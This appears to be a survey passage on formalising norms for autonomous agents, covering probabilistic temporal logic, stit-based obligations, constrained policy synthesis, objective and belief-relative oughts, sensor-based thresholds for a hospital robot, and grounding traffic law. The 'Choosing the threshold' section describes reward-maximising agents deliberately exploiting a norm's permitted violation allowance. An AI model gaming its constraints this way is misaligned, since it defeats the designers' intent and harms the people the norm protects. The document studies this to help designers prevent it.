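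Shea-Blymyer and Abbas (2021), in *Algorithmic Ethics*, met the same problem with self-driving cars. They wrote "do not hit someone from behind" as a duty to ensure that no such collision happens, and noted that no present action is likely to ensure this over a long horizon. The car would therefore keep violating the rule trivially. Their alternative forbids only actions that make a collision certain when the car could have avoided it. This rule is easy to satisfy, but it also allows the car to take a 90% risk of a collision.

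A probability bound allows something in between. Probabilistic computation tree logic (PCTL) adds such bounds to temporal logic. It has path formulas, which are true or false of a trace and use the familiar operators X, U, F and G, and state formulas, which are true or false at a state. The operator P links them: P≥q[φ] is true at a state if the traces that start there and satisfy φ have a total probability of at least q. The drone's norm becomes

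P≥0.75[G¬playground].

A policy that always makes two moves beside the playground complies, and one that always makes three does not.

Bounds can also be nested. On the ward, P≥0.99[G(breach → P≥0.95[F≤2 alert])] requires that, in at least 99% of runs, whenever a breach occurs, the robot has at least a 95% probability of alerting the nurse within two steps.

Once the designer has fixed the policy, they can check a simple bound by solving a set of linear equations, one for each state. Suppose the ward robot has gone into an empty room to leave a tray. Each minute, it leaves with probability 0.80, treatment begins around it with probability 0.05, and otherwise nothing changes. If x is the probability that it is caught inside during treatment, then x = 0.05 + 0.15x, so x is about 0.059. The probability that it avoids this is about 0.941, which meets a bound of 0.90 but not one of 0.95.

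### Expected Act Utilitarian logic

PCTL describes what will probably happen under a policy and, like LTL, has no operator for "ought". Shea-Blymyer and Abbas, in *Generating Deontic Obligations From Utility-Maximizing Systems*, added one to make Expected Act Utilitarian logic (EAU). It belongs to the family of stit logics, named after the phrase "sees to it that", and its models have these parts:

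- A *moment* is a point at which the agent may have a choice. Moments form a tree that branches towards the future.
- A *history* is one complete branch of the tree. Value(h) is a number for how good history h is.
- An *action* K is the set of histories that are still possible once the agent has taken it.
- Pr(m′|m) is the probability that the action taken at moment m leads to moment m′.

An MDP unrolls into such a tree. Each visit to a state becomes a moment, each run becomes a history, and the value of a history is its discounted sum of rewards.

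The quality Q of an action is its expected value, assuming that the agent chooses well afterwards. If no further choices follow, Q(K) is the average value of the histories in K, weighted by probability. Otherwise,

Q(K) = Σ Pr(m′|m) · max Q(K′),

where the sum runs over the moments m′ that K can lead to, and the maximum is over the actions K′ available at m′. An action is optimal if no other action at that moment has a higher Q.

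The formula [α cstit: A] means that agent α sees to it that A (the "c" is for the logician Brian Chellas). It is true if A holds on every history in the action α takes, so chance cannot prevent A. The obligation ⊗[α cstit: A] is true at a moment if every optimal action at that moment guarantees A. In both formulas, A can be a PCTL formula, so an agent can be obligated to ensure that something is likely.

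*Formal Ethical Obligations* illustrates the definitions with a small tree. The agent chooses between K1 and K2 at moment m. K1 leads to a second moment, m′, where the agent chooses between K3 and K4.

| History | Actions | Probability, given the actions | True on it | Value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| h1 | K1, then K3 | 1.0 | A | 7 |
| h2 | K1, then K4 | 0.7 | B | 8 |
| h3 | K1, then K4 | 0.3 | B | 4 |
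| h4 | K2 | 0.5 | B | 10 |
| h5 | K2 | 0.5 | B | 5 |

The calculation works backwards from the later choice:

- Q(K3) = 7.0
- Q(K4) = 0.7 × 8 + 0.3 × 4 = 6.8
- Q(K1) = the larger of these = 7.0
- Q(K2) = 0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × 5 = 7.5

K2 is optimal at m, and B is true on both of K2's histories, so the agent ought to see to it that B. If it takes K1 anyway, its duty changes at m′, where K3 is optimal, so it now ought to see to it that A.

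The 2021 work on cars used an older logic without probabilities, in which one action beats another only if it is at least as good however things turn out. Neither K1 nor K2 beats the other here, because K1 can lead to a 7 where K2 leads to a 5, and K2 can lead to a 10. So both would count as optimal, and the agent would have no duty to bring about either A or B.

If the value of h1 changes from 7 to 10, Q(K1) rises to 10 and K1 becomes optimal. The agent no longer has a duty to ensure B, since B is false on h1. But it does not gain a duty to ensure A, because K1 as a set of histories still contains h2 and h3, where the agent later chooses K4 and A is false.

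This is odd for an agent that will certainly choose K3. *Formal Ethical Obligations* therefore adds strategic obligations, written ⊗[α s-stit: A], which hold if A is true on every history that can occur when the agent follows an optimal strategy. If h1 has value 7, the optimal strategy starts with K2 and the agent's strategic obligation is to ensure B. If h1 has value 10, the optimal strategy is K1 and then K3, and the obligation is to ensure A. The strategic version suits a trained agent that runs one policy indefinitely. The momentary version is more cautious and seems better if someone else may make the later choices.

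In EAU, an agent can always ensure what it ought to ensure and, as in standard deontic logic, its duties never conflict. At noon in room 12, the robot's expected reward would therefore determine whether it ought to go in or stay out, and the other rule would not appear as a duty. Designers who want to represent both rules have to weigh them in some other way. *A Deontic Stit Logic Based on Beliefs and Expected Utility* (Ramírez Abarca and Broersen, 2021) defines a similar "ought" but computes expected utility from the agent's own beliefs, which matters when the agent cannot see the state.

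### Checking and changing the drone's policy

The model checker in *Formal Ethical Obligations* tests whether the drone has the strategic duty to avoid the playground with probability at least 0.75. It computes the optimal policy, then checks the PCTL formula on the runs that policy allows. It can handle MDPs with tens of thousands of states. If several policies are equally good, it checks only one, chosen by a tie-breaking rule, although the definition requires all of them to satisfy the formula. A positive result may therefore depend on which policy the rule selects.

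A "no" means that a drone flying for maximum reward does not stay out of the playground often enough. In EAU's terms, the drone does not have the duty. The designers' reward function fails to produce the behavior they require, so they have to change something.

The paper's second algorithm directly adjusts the probabilities that make up the policy. It calculates how a small change in each would affect both the expected reward and the probability of satisfying the formula, then gradually changes the policy until the formula holds. The paper contrasts this with the standard constrained MDP, which limits a discounted cost. Discounting suits norms badly because, with a discount factor of 0.95, entering the playground at step 50 would count for about 8% as much as entering it at the start.

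Makarova and Abbas take a different route, adapting policy improvement, a standard method in reinforcement learning. For a bound of λ, their algorithm works as follows:

1. Start from a policy that satisfies the bound.
2. For every state, compute the expected reward and the probability of satisfying the norm under the current policy.
3. At each state, compute the same probability for each available action, assuming that the agent takes it once and then returns to the current policy. Discard the actions for which the result is below λ.
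4. Switch to the remaining action with the highest expected reward, if it improves on the current one.
5. Stop when a full pass changes nothing.

According to the theorem, the algorithm ends with a policy that satisfies the bound, and no change to that policy at a single state can improve it without breaking the bound. A policy that differs at several states may still be better.

The proof has a gap, because step 3 tests the bound at each state separately, while the norm applies from the start of the run. Suppose λ is 0.75 and the drone gets through the first stage of its flight safely with probability 0.8. If the second stage is perfectly safe, the policy complies. The algorithm would still adopt a faster second-stage action that is safe with probability 0.76, because 0.76 is above λ, but the whole flight would then be safe with probability only 0.8 × 0.76 ≈ 0.61. Recomputing the probability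 from the start state before accepting each change would close the gap.

The tests used models small enough that the true optimum could be found by trying every policy. On a four-state model, the algorithm raised the expected reward from 69.98 to the optimum of 71.05. On a six-state model, it stopped at 26.03, while the best compliant policy achieved 78.71. Letting the algorithm sometimes pick a permitted action at random helped it avoid getting stuck on suboptimal policies, but with a harder formula it found the optimum in only 42 of 100 trials, even at the best setting.

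The method also considers only policies that always take the same action in the same state. *Optimal Constrained sc-LTL Planning in MDPs via Switching Policies* (Xuan and Wang, 2026) gives an example of how much worse such policies can perform. In a version set on the ward, a robot's goal is to make a delivery, and it must visit a disinfection station with probability at least 0.9. Once it has delivered, it can no longer disinfect. On half of all mornings the station is busy, and each attempt to get in succeeds with probability 0.1, but the robot can try any number of times. On the other mornings it has time to disinfect or to deliver, but not both.

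Under the best policy, the robot keeps trying to disinfect on busy mornings until it succeeds, and then delivers. On the other mornings, it disinfects with probability 0.8 and delivers with probability 0.2. Overall, it disinfects on 90% of mornings and delivers on 60%. Without randomising, it can deliver on only 50%. If it also has no memory, it never delivers, because it cannot tell whether it has already disinfected and so must keep trying forever.

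Xuan and Wang compute the best policy with a linear program, a kind of optimisation problem that computers solve efficiently. Their method covers only goals and norms that a finite stretch of trace can fulfil, such as visiting a place, so it can't handle "never enter the playground". Ohlmann, Hamel-De le Court and Belardinelli (2025) report in *Synthesis of Safety Specifications for Probabilistic Systems* that linear programming also efficiently finds a policy for several avoidance bounds at once. Nested bounds are much harder. If policies may use memory and randomness, nobody knows whether any algorithm can always decide whether some policy satisfies a given PCTL formula. Ohlmann and colleagues provide an algorithm for a restricted class of nested formulas without "or" or "next". It works if some policy can meet every bound with a little to spare.

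### When the reward is wrong

If a duty is whatever the optimal actions guarantee, a badly chosen reward creates bad duties. For example, a nurse robot rewarded for each patient it sees may acquire a duty to rush.

Shea-Blymyer and Abbas reply that every utility function already contains values, and that the danger is leaving them implicit. Model checking can make them explicit. In their example, a designer confirms that the robot has a duty to help a patient eventually, but is surprised to find that it also has a duty to sometimes speed away after helping. She can then correct the design. They add that "utilitarian" in the logic's name refers only to how the logic evaluates histories, and does not commit anyone to an ethical theory.

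The designer still has to find the surprising duty. Even short formulas can yield more than 100,000 valid obligations, most of them trivial, such as a duty to start in the starting state. Shea-Blymyer and Abbas built a tool that asks a person to rate obligations from 0 to 100, learns what interests that person, and searches for similar obligations. In a pilot study with four graduate students, the tool's suggestions scored 66 on average, compared with 13 for random valid obligations. This shows that the tool can learn a person's interests. However, the test environment was a grid with a cliff and no ethical content, so the study does not show that the tool would catch the speeding nurse.

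The reply is good as a debugging method but weaker as a defence of the definition. In EAU, the duty to speed is as valid as the duty to help, and the designer's judgement that the duty to speed is wrong comes from outside the logic.

Makarova and Abbas face a related difficulty. They assume the norm follows from a second, unstated reward, separate from the mission's, but they suspect that for some norms no step-by-step reward exists. Someone would then have to specify which histories are best, and doing that precisely requires a logical formula, which is what the designer started with. They acknowledge this circularity, and their algorithm avoids it in practice by working from the PCTL formula alone and never using the second reward. With the norm written as a formula, a mistake in the mission's reward can make the robot slow or useless, but it doesn't change what the norm requires.

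### Choosing the threshold

A bound that sounds strict for one run can permit many violations over the life of a machine. The table shows what each bound allows over 10,000 runs if the agent uses its whole allowance. The last column assumes that runs are independent.

| Required probability of compliance per run | Average violations in 10,000 runs | Chance of no violation at all |
|---|---|---|
| 0.75 | 2,500 | practically zero |
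| 0.99 | 100 | practically zero |
| 0.999 | 10 | 0.00005 |
| 0.9999 | 1 | 0.37 |
| 0.99999 | 0.1 | 0.90 |

A robot that enters rooms 40 times a day makes 10,000 visits in about eight months. If the hospital wants at most a 5% chance of even one violation in that time, it must require a probability of compliance of about 0.999995 per visit. The designer should start from the number of violations tolerable over the machine's life and work back to the bound for a single run. The bound also doesn't reflect how bad a run is, since one that breaks G¬playground once counts the same as one that breaks it fifty times.

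An agent that maximises reward has an incentive to use the full probability of violation that its norm allows. In the disinfection example, chance plays no part on the quieter mornings and the robot could disinfect every time, yet the best policy deliberately skips disinfection on one such morning in five. Likewise, a drone that could avoid the playground would still satisfy its norm if it flew straight through on one flight in four. If the threshold came from component failure rates, as Makarova and Abbas suggest it often does, the agent is taking shortcuts with an allowance the designer meant for accidents.

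A second norm can separate the two. For the drone, a designer could add

P≥1[G(¬playground → P≤0.1[X playground])],

which requires that from any square outside the playground, the chance of being inside it after the next move is at most 0.1. Slipping in from one side is within this limit. Steering in has a 70% chance of success and is not. The designer can enforce the rule simply by removing the forbidden moves from the drone's options, and keep the 0.75 bound to limit how often it flies close enough to slip.

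All these figures depend on the model. If stronger wind means that only half of all moves succeed, each wrong direction has a probability of one in six, and the flight with two moves beside the playground stays clear with probability 0.69 instead of 0.81. The same policy that passed the check now breaks the norm. *Constrained and Robust Policy Synthesis with Satisfiability-Modulo-Probabilistic-Model-Checking* (Heck, Macák and colleagues, 2025) presents a method that searches for policies that still perform well when the MDP's details vary, and tests it on a few hundred benchmarks. A simpler precaution is to check the norm at the worst wind in which the hospital would let the drone fly.

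## Writing norms that depend on facts the agent cannot see

The drone always knows which square it is in, but the ward robot does not know whether treatment is under way in room 12. Its norm therefore has to specify whether the trigger for the prohibition is the treatment itself, the robot's belief that it is under way, or what the robot would have believed if it had checked properly.

### Facts, beliefs and what the agent should have found out

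In *The Logic of Knowledge Based Obligation*, Pacuit, Parikh and Cogan use medical examples to show that ignorance removes some duties but not others. Uma, a doctor, has no duty to treat her sick neighbour until his daughter tells her he is ill. But a hospital whose patient is having a heart attack "cannot plead ignorance", because it has a duty to know its patients' condition at all times.

Even a careful agent can be misinformed. Ramírez Abarca and Broersen describe an anaesthetist who reads on a patient's chart, wrongly, that he has not eaten for many hours. She gives him an anaesthetic that is deadly after a recent meal, and he dies. She ought to have withheld the drug given the facts, but ought to have administered it given her beliefs. Ramírez Abarca and Broersen conclude that she caused the death but was not culpable for it. Their logic has a separate operator for each kind of "ought".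 It builds on work such as *A Logic of Objective and Subjective Oughts (full paper with proofs)* (2019), which drew the distinction to solve puzzles the philosopher John Horty raised about knowledge and obligation.

The table applies the three standards to the ward robot when it enters room 12 without a call.

| What happened | Judged by the facts | Judged by its belief | Judged by what it should have found out |
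|---|---|---|---|
| It checked properly, the sensor was wrong, and a nurse is at work | Violation | No violation | No violation |
| It assumed the room was free without checking, and a nurse is at work | Violation | No violation | Violation |
| It assumed the room was free without checking, and the room is free | No violation | No violation | No intrusion, but a failure to check |

Only the standard in the last column distinguishes a negligent robot from an unlucky one. To use it, the hospital needs a second norm that requires the robot to check, and must decide how much checking is enough.

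### The miners case

In *Ifs and Oughts*, Kolodny and MacFarlane (2010) discuss a well-known counterexample to the rule that an agent who is unsure of the facts should do whatever is most likely to be right given the facts. Ten miners are trapped together in shaft A or shaft B, and the rescuers do not know which. Flood water is coming, and the rescuers have enough sandbags to block only one shaft. Blocking a shaft sends all the water into the other. If they block neither, both shafts half fill and one miner drowns.

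| Action | Saved if the miners are in A | Saved if they are in B | Average, if A and B are equally likely |
|---|---|---|---|
| Block A | 10 | 0 | 5 |
| Block B | 0 | 10 | 5 |
| Block neither | 9 | 9 | 9 |

The rescuers don't know which shaft the miners are in, so they ought to block neither. But if the miners are in A, blocking A is best, and if they are in B, blocking B is best. The rescuers therefore ought to do something they know is not the best act in either case. The ward robot may face a milder version of this problem when it brings lunch. If treatment is under way, it should come back later with a hot meal, and if not, it should take the tray in. Leaving the tray on a table outside the door is second best in both cases, but it may be the right choice if the robot cannot tell which case it is in.

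The example also raises a problem for conditional norms. "If the miners are in A, we ought to block A" sounds true, and so does the same sentence about B. The miners are in one or the other, so factual detachment, applied to each case in turn, implies that the rescuers ought to block A or ought to block B. This contradicts the conclusion that they ought to block neither.

One response is that what people ought to do depends on all the facts, so the rescuers really ought to block the correct shaft. But they cannot act on that duty, because they do not know which shaft it is. They also cannot simply do what is probably best given the facts. Kolodny and MacFarlane point out that a driver at a blind country crossroads would be wrong to speed through, even though there is very probably no car coming, in which case speeding would be best. If the hazard were a mud puddle, speeding would not be wrong,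 even with the same probabilities and the same ranking of outcomes, so what the driver ought to do also depends on how bad the worst outcome is.

Another response is that duties depend only on what the agent knows. This gives the right answer for the rescuers, but it implies that good advice can be false. Suppose someone who knows that the miners are in A tells the rescuers, "You ought to block A." On this view the adviser's statement is false, because given what the rescuers know, they ought to block neither. A nurse's correction of the robot would be false for the same reason.

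Kolodny and MacFarlane conclude that the ranking of possible worlds from better to worse itself changes with the information available, and that "ought q" does not always follow from "if p, ought q" and p. *A Partition-Based Semantics for Deontic Modals* (Caso, 2025) takes up their claim that this dependence on information is essential to how words like "ought" work.

*How Knowledge Triggers Obligation* (Grossi, Kooi and colleagues, 2021) replaces factual detachment with epistemic detachment, in which the obligation follows only when the agent knows that the condition holds. In the paper's model of Uma's case, the daughter's shout rules out the worlds in which the neighbour is well, so Uma then has a duty to treat him. In the miners case, the rescuers do not know which condition holds, so neither duty follows. But the logic also makes obligatory whatever is true in all the best worlds the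 agent considers possible. If the designer ranks worlds only by lives saved, the best ones are those in which the rescuers guessed right and all ten miners live. The rescuers block a shaft in all of those worlds, so they would have a duty to block a shaft. The designer can avoid this by making the ranking depend on what the agent knows, which the logic allows.

Muñoz and Spencer, in *Knowledge of Objective 'Oughts'*, use the same step to attack a more modest principle, that an agent who knows what the facts require ought to do it. The rescuers know that the facts require them to block one particular shaft. Blocking that shaft entails blocking a shaft, so they also know that the facts require them to block a shaft, yet they ought not to block one. The argument assumes that a duty to do one thing brings a duty to do whatever it entails. Some philosophers reject this assumption because it implies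 that anyone with a duty to post a letter also has a duty to post it or burn it.

### A logic of norms and beliefs

Engesser and Ciabattoni block that inference by leaving "post or burn" out of the language. They restrict norms to simple statements, partly following the Mīmāṃsā school of Sanskrit philosophy, which held that each command has a single goal. A program can then treat "O inside" as another symbol, true or false independently of "inside". At noon in room 12, "O inside" and "F inside" can both be true without contradiction.

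The designer lists the conditional norms explicitly, as O(p | q) or F(p | q). If they were ordinary "if … then" statements, "if treatment is under way, the robot must sing" would count as a norm in force on a quiet ward, because its condition is false. Instead, the logic adds detachment as an axiom:

O(p | q) ∧ q → Op, and likewise for F.

To test whether a set of statements is consistent, a program adds one such implication for each conditional norm and passes the result to a propositional logic solver. The problem is NP-complete, so in the worst case it is as hard as propositional satisfiability.

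This result covers the part of the logic without beliefs. The full logic adds two operators, defined over the worlds the agent considers possible. B q means that q holds in all of those worlds, so the agent believes q. B̂ q means that q holds in at least one, so the agent cannot rule q out. An agent's beliefs are consistent, and it always knows what it believes, but its beliefs can be false. Engesser and Ciabattoni conjecture that satisfiability in the full logic is PSPACE-complete, which researchers generally expect to be harder.

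Detachment also applies to the agent's beliefs, because every world the agent considers possible must satisfy the axiom. If the robot believes that the norm F(inside | treatment) exists and that treatment is under way, it also believes that being inside is forbidden.

Norms can have beliefs as their conditions, and a small change of operator matters a great deal:

- F(inside | B treatment) forbids the robot to be inside if it believes treatment is under way.
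- F(inside | B̂ treatment) forbids it to be inside if it cannot rule treatment out.

A robot with no information about the room is allowed to enter under the first wording but not under the second. Under either wording, the prohibition can be in force without the robot believing that it is, if nobody has told the robot about the norm.

The logic cannot express a duty to have a particular belief, so "the robot ought to have found out" has to become a duty to act, such as O(look | delivery_due).

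### Minimising violations, by belief and by fact

When an agent cannot obey every norm, it needs a way to choose. Engesser and Ciabattoni define an optimisation problem with these parts:

- the facts that the agent cannot change, including what it believes;
- the decisions open to it;
- a list of norms, each with a whole-number weight for how serious a violation is.

A decision violates a conditional obligation if the norm exists, its condition holds and the required statement is false. It violates a conditional prohibition if the norm exists, its condition holds and the prohibited statement is true. The objective cost of a decision is the total weight of the norms it violates given the actual facts. The subjective cost is the highest total compatible with the agent's beliefs. The agent chooses the decision with the lowest cost.

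In the paper's main example, an autonomous car should move right if an ambulance is approaching from behind (weight 1) and must not move right if a cyclist is there (weight 2). The car knows about the ambulance but has no belief about whether a cyclist is there.

| Decision | Cost if there is no cyclist | Cost if there is a cyclist | Subjective cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Move right | 0 | 2 | 2 |
| Stay in lane | 1 | 1 | 1 |

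The car should stay in its lane, given what it believes. If there is actually no cyclist, the objectively best decision is to move right, so the best decision depends on which standard is used.

Engesser and Ciabattoni assume the worst case because they consider the best case unrealistic, and because an average would need the possible situations to be equally likely. If outcomes are compared by number of deaths, their rule gives the correct answer in the miners case, since blocking neither shaft loses at most one miner and blocking either could lose ten. But the rule doesn't take probability into account. Rescuers who were 99% sure that the miners were in A would still block neither and lose one, although blocking A would lose only 0.1 on average. Likewise, the car would hold up the ambulance for a one-in-a-million chance of a cyclist. If the car can estimate that chance, a weighted average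 is better, and with these weights it favours moving right whenever the chance is below one half.

The subjective and objective costs are always equal if the problem is local and truthful and every available decision is consistent with the facts. A problem is local if the condition of each norm concerns only the agent's own beliefs. The agent must also have a definite belief about whether each norm exists, and must either control what the norm requires or forbids or have a definite belief about it. A problem is truthful if none of the agent's beliefs about the fixed facts are false, though the agent may be ignorant of some of those facts.

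Engesser and Ciabattoni rewrite the car's norms to make its problem local. The car should move right if it believes an ambulance is coming and can rule out a cyclist, and must not move right if it cannot rule one out. The two conditions can't both hold, so the norms never conflict. A car that is unsure about the cyclist stays in lane and incurs no penalty under either standard.

But the ambulance is still stuck behind the car. Staying in lane used to carry a penalty of 1 if there was no cyclist, and now carries none, because the norm no longer depends on the facts. The danger is even clearer for the anaesthetist: if her norm were "give the drug if you believe the patient has not eaten", the fatal injection would count as perfect compliance. Norms about beliefs are good instructions because the agent can always tell whether they apply. A hospital that also wants to know how often patients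 come to harm should keep the norm about facts as a separate measure.

Local problems are also easier to compute. Engesser and Ciabattoni translate them into weighted partial MaxSAT, a standard problem with mature solvers. It has hard constraints, which a solution must satisfy, and soft constraints, each of which has a penalty if broken. The translation takes four steps:

1. Create a true-or-false variable for each decision, and make the limits on allowed decisions hard constraints.
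2. In each norm's violation condition, replace every statement about the agent's beliefs with "true" or "false". Only decision variables remain.
3. For each norm, add a variable that a hard constraint makes true exactly when the norm is violated.
4. Add a soft constraint that this variable be false, with the norm's weight as the penalty.

In the rewritten car example, the first norm's violation condition becomes "false" and the second's becomes "the car moves right". The solver then keeps the car in its lane, which incurs no penalty. The translation takes polynomial time and yields exactly the subjectively best decisions, which are also objectively best if the problem is truthful. Engesser and Ciabattoni have not yet implemented it, and they leave non-local problems to future work.

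### Actions that gain information

The optimisation problem takes the agent's beliefs as given. Under the rewritten norms, a car that never looks for cyclists complies perfectly by staying in lane. Deontic Action Model Logic, which *From Actions to Obligations* introduces, represents how actions change what agents know. It derives obligations as follows:

1. Give each possible world a number for how desirable it is.
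2. For each available action, keep only the worlds that are compatible with taking it. If the action informs someone, this step removes the worlds that the information rules out.
3. Average the values of the worlds that the agent still considers possible.
4. The agent ought to take the action with the highest average. If several are tied, each is obligatory.

In the miners case, the averages are 5, 5 and 9, so the agent ought to block neither shaft.

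A second example adapts a case from Pacuit and colleagues. Alice must choose between two drugs for a patient. The first almost always works, but is useless if the patient has a particular allergy. The second works 40% of the time, with or without the allergy. Bethany knows that the patient has the allergy, but Alice does not. For Alice, the first drug averages (100 + 0) / 2 = 50 and the second averages 40, so she ought to give the first. If Bethany tells her, Alice can rule out the worlds without the allergy. The first drug then scores 0, so Alice ought to give the second. The paper concludes that Bethany ought to tell her.

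Bethany's own averages do not support this conclusion. She thinks Alice might give either drug, so the average is (0 + 40) / 2 = 20 whether Bethany speaks or stays silent. The formula for her duty favours speaking only because it also requires Alice to end up knowing about the allergy. A better argument is that Bethany can predict what Alice will do. If Bethany stays silent, Alice will give the first drug, which will fail, and if Bethany speaks, Alice will give the second, which has a 40% chance of working.

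The logic treats all worlds as equally likely, and probabilities and actions with several possible results are left to future work. Modelling a sensor reading requires both, since the robot cannot choose which reading it gets. The standard method in decision theory is to work out the best response to each possible result, then average over the results. Suppose half of all patients have the allergy and Alice could test for it. She would give the first drug to those without it and the second to the rest, for an average success rate of 0.5 × 100% + 0.5 × 40% = 70%. Without the test the rate is 50%, so the test is worth taking if its drawbacks amount to less than a 20-point drop in the success rate.

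### How many times the robot should look

A noisy sensor never makes the ward robot completely certain. Ramírez Abarca and Broersen count something as a belief only if the agent gives it probability 1, which the robot never does. Engesser and Ciabattoni's B̂ has the opposite problem, because the robot can never rule treatment out and so could never enter. The hospital needs a probability threshold between the two.

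Suppose the robot may enter uncalled only if it assigns a probability of at most 1% to treatment being under way. A designer can derive such a threshold by comparing how bad the two possible mistakes are. If p is the probability that treatment is under way, the expected harm of entering is p times the harm of an intrusion, and the expected harm of staying out is (1 − p) times the harm of a needlessly missed delivery. The two are equal at p = 0.01 when an intrusion is 99 times as bad as a missed delivery.

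Before it checks the sensor, the robot's probability is 0.2. The sensor is right 90% of the time, whether or not treatment is under way. After one "free" reading, Bayes' rule gives

0.2 × 0.1 / (0.2 × 0.1 + 0.8 × 0.9) = 0.02 / 0.74 ≈ 0.027.

The rest of the calculation is easier with odds. The odds of treatment start at 1 to 4, each "free" reading divides them by 9, and each "treatment" reading multiplies them by 9.

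| Readings | Odds of treatment | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1 to 4 | 20% |
| One "free" | 1 to 36 | 2.7% |
| Two "free", with independent errors | 1 to 324 | 0.3% |
| One "free", one "treatment" | 1 to 4 | 20% |

One reading is not enough and two are. The threshold alone does not oblige the robot to look, since it could comply by never going in. Together with the duty to deliver, however, it creates a duty to look twice. With *high* standing for "the probability of treatment is above 1%", the designer can write this as two norms:

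- F(inside | high ∧ ¬called)
- O(look | delivery_due ∧ high)

The duty to look lasts until the probability is low enough or the delivery is no longer due. A separate program computes *high* for each room. Redefining B as "at least 99% sure" would be a mistake, because in the logic an agent that believes each of twenty rooms is free also believes that all of them are. But if each room independently has a 0.9% chance of being in use, the chance that at least one is in use is about one in six.

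Taking a second reading greatly reduces intrusions and modestly reduces deliveries. If the robot enters after a single "free" reading, it goes in on 74% of visits and interrupts treatment on one visit in 50. If it takes exactly two readings and requires both to be "free", it goes in on 65% of visits and interrupts treatment on one in 500. At 40 visits a day, the single-reading rule leads to an intrusion on most days, while the two-reading rule leads to one about every twelve days.

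The number of looks the robot needs also depends on the starting probability. During the morning round of dressing changes it might be 0.5, and two "free" readings would then leave 1.2%, so the robot would have to look a third time. The program must count every reading, not just the last two. If the sensor shows "treatment" and then "free" twice, the probability is 2.7%, and a robot that ignored the first reading would enter too early. But readings should lose weight as they age, because treatments end.

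All this assumes that the sensor's errors are independent, but a drawn curtain that hides the nurse from one reading will also hide her from the next, two seconds later. Suppose that, with some probability, the second reading repeats the first, right or wrong, and is otherwise independent of it.

| Chance that the second reading repeats the first | Probability of treatment after two "free" readings |
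|---|---|
| 0% | 0.3% |
| 25% | 0.97% |
| 50% | 1.6% |
| 100% | 2.7% |

Above about 26%, two looks no longer meet the threshold. If the readings are fully correlated, the second look adds nothing, and a robot that treats them as independent will underestimate the risk by a factor of nine.

Taking more readings may not help either. Suppose the sensor is stuck on "free" during 5% of visits and otherwise works as before. The probability of treatment falls to 1.7% after three "free" readings and then starts to rise, because a long run of identical readings makes it more likely that the sensor is stuck, so an unbroken run of "free" readings could never meet the 1% threshold. One "treatment" reading would prove that the sensor was not stuck, and together with three "free" readings it would bring the probability of treatment to 0.3%. But in a free room, the sensor reads "treatment" only by mistake,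 so the robot would have to wait for an error. A better norm would require a second source of information whose errors have different causes, such as the treatment schedule or a knock on the door. To decide how many readings and which sources are enough, the designer needs error rates measured on the ward, including how often the errors occur together.

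## Tying the words of a norm to sensor readings and measurements

Measured error rates show how reliable the ward robot's door sensor is, but they don't determine whether the robot counts as inside a room when it reaches through the doorway from the corridor. A program that tracks only the centre of the robot's base will report that it is outside. The conclusion derived from that report is logically correct, but the arm still ends up over the patient's bed.

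A written rule goes through three translations before it affects a machine's movements. Someone turns the text into a formula. Software then uses sensor data to decide whether each term in the formula is true, which is called grounding. Finally, a planner turns the result, such as "being inside is forbidden", into a limit on where the machine may move. Waldner, Kantaros and colleagues (2026), in *Legislating World-Model-Based Planning with Legal Reasoning*, built a system that includes all three and measured the errors in the last two.

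### From text to formula

German traffic law says that the distance to the car ahead must generally be large enough to stop safely even if that car brakes suddenly. Lin, Illing and Althoff (2025), in *SanDRA*, write this as

G(precedes → keeps_safe_distance).

The word "generally" has no counterpart in the formula. If another driver swerves into the gap, the car behind immediately violates the formula, even though the other driver caused the violation. Lin and colleagues omit this case for simplicity. *Formalization of Interstate Traffic Rules in Temporal Logic*, by Maierhofer, Rettinger and colleagues, gives a fuller version that allows the car three seconds to restore the gap. A program can check either formula without error, so checking does not show which is closer to the law.

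Maierhofer and colleagues collect statutes, court decisions and lawyers' advice, restate each rule in precise ordinary language, define the terms it needs (such as "in the same lane"), and then combine the terms into a temporal formula. The restatement is the most useful step for catching mistakes, because lawyers who do not read temporal logic can check it.

Sometimes the wording of the norm is itself flawed. Shea-Blymyer and Abbas formalised part of Responsibility-Sensitive Safety, Intel's proposed rules for self-driving cars, and showed that the rules allow a car to facilitate an accident.

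Language models could do some of this work, but a rule with the wrong condition applies in the wrong places. *Towards Lawful Autonomous Driving* (Jian, Yu and colleagues, 2026) divides Chinese traffic law into 310 provisions and has models choose tags from a list of 227 for the situations each one covers. Without help, a small open model, Qwen3-8B, found 95.6% of the correct tags, but only 19.3% of the tags it chose were correct. It often attached "intersection" to provisions that only mentioned traffic lights. After training on labelled examples, 87.3% of its choices were correct, but it missed 61% of the correct tags. The paper's method, which learns a separate prompt for each tag, found 95.3% of the correct tags, and 76.3% of its choices were correct. Wrong tags can make a car needlessly cautious, but missing tags are more dangerous because the rule never applies and the log contains no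 sign that it should have.

### An arm, a cube and a forbidden cell

In the experiment by Waldner and colleagues, a simulated robot arm pushes a 9 cm cube across a three-by-three grid of cells, each 13.3 cm wide. The arm has to move the cube from one outer cell to the opposite one, and the direct route crosses the centre cell, which is off limits. The rules are in defeasible deontic logic, so some can override others:

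- The cube must stay out of the centre cell. If it gets in, the arm must move it to the nearest legal cell.
- When a sign turns yellow, the arm must first take the cube to a yellow check-in cell.
- If the cube reaches the check-in without having crossed the centre, the sign turns green and the centre becomes legal.
- If the cube has already crossed the centre, the sign turns red and the arm must stop moving.

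The sign responds to the cube's true position, which the planner never receives. The planner gets a camera image and the arm's joint readings. A world model, a neural network trained to predict what will happen next, encodes the image as a list of numbers and predicts how a push would change them. Two trained probes estimate the cube's position and the sign's colour from those numbers. The rules use these estimates as facts. The planner compares possible sequences of up to three pushes, carries out the first push of the best one, and plans again.

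Three agents share this machinery and differ in how they treat a predicted violation. The unconstrained agent ignores it. The penalised agent adds 6.7 cm, half a cell, to the plan's remaining distance from the goal. The law-following agent discards the plan. A fourth agent follows the same rules as the law-following one but uses the simulator's true positions. Each agent did 400 runs, with 50 variations on each of eight tasks.

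The law-following agent complied in 64.7% of runs, 5.9 times as often as the unconstrained one. It reached the goal in 66.2% of runs, while the unconstrained agent almost always did. Much of the gap in reaching the goal comes from the red sign, because a cube that strays into the centre can leave the arm frozen. With perfect perception, the same rules and planner produced compliance in 93% of runs, so perception errors account for the 28.3-point difference in compliance.

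The rules influenced the agent's choices. When it could push the cube into the centre, it did so 7.4% of the time under the prohibition and 53.5% of the time under a green sign. Applying the rules took only 16.6 milliseconds per decision, compared with 12.5 seconds of planning for each push.

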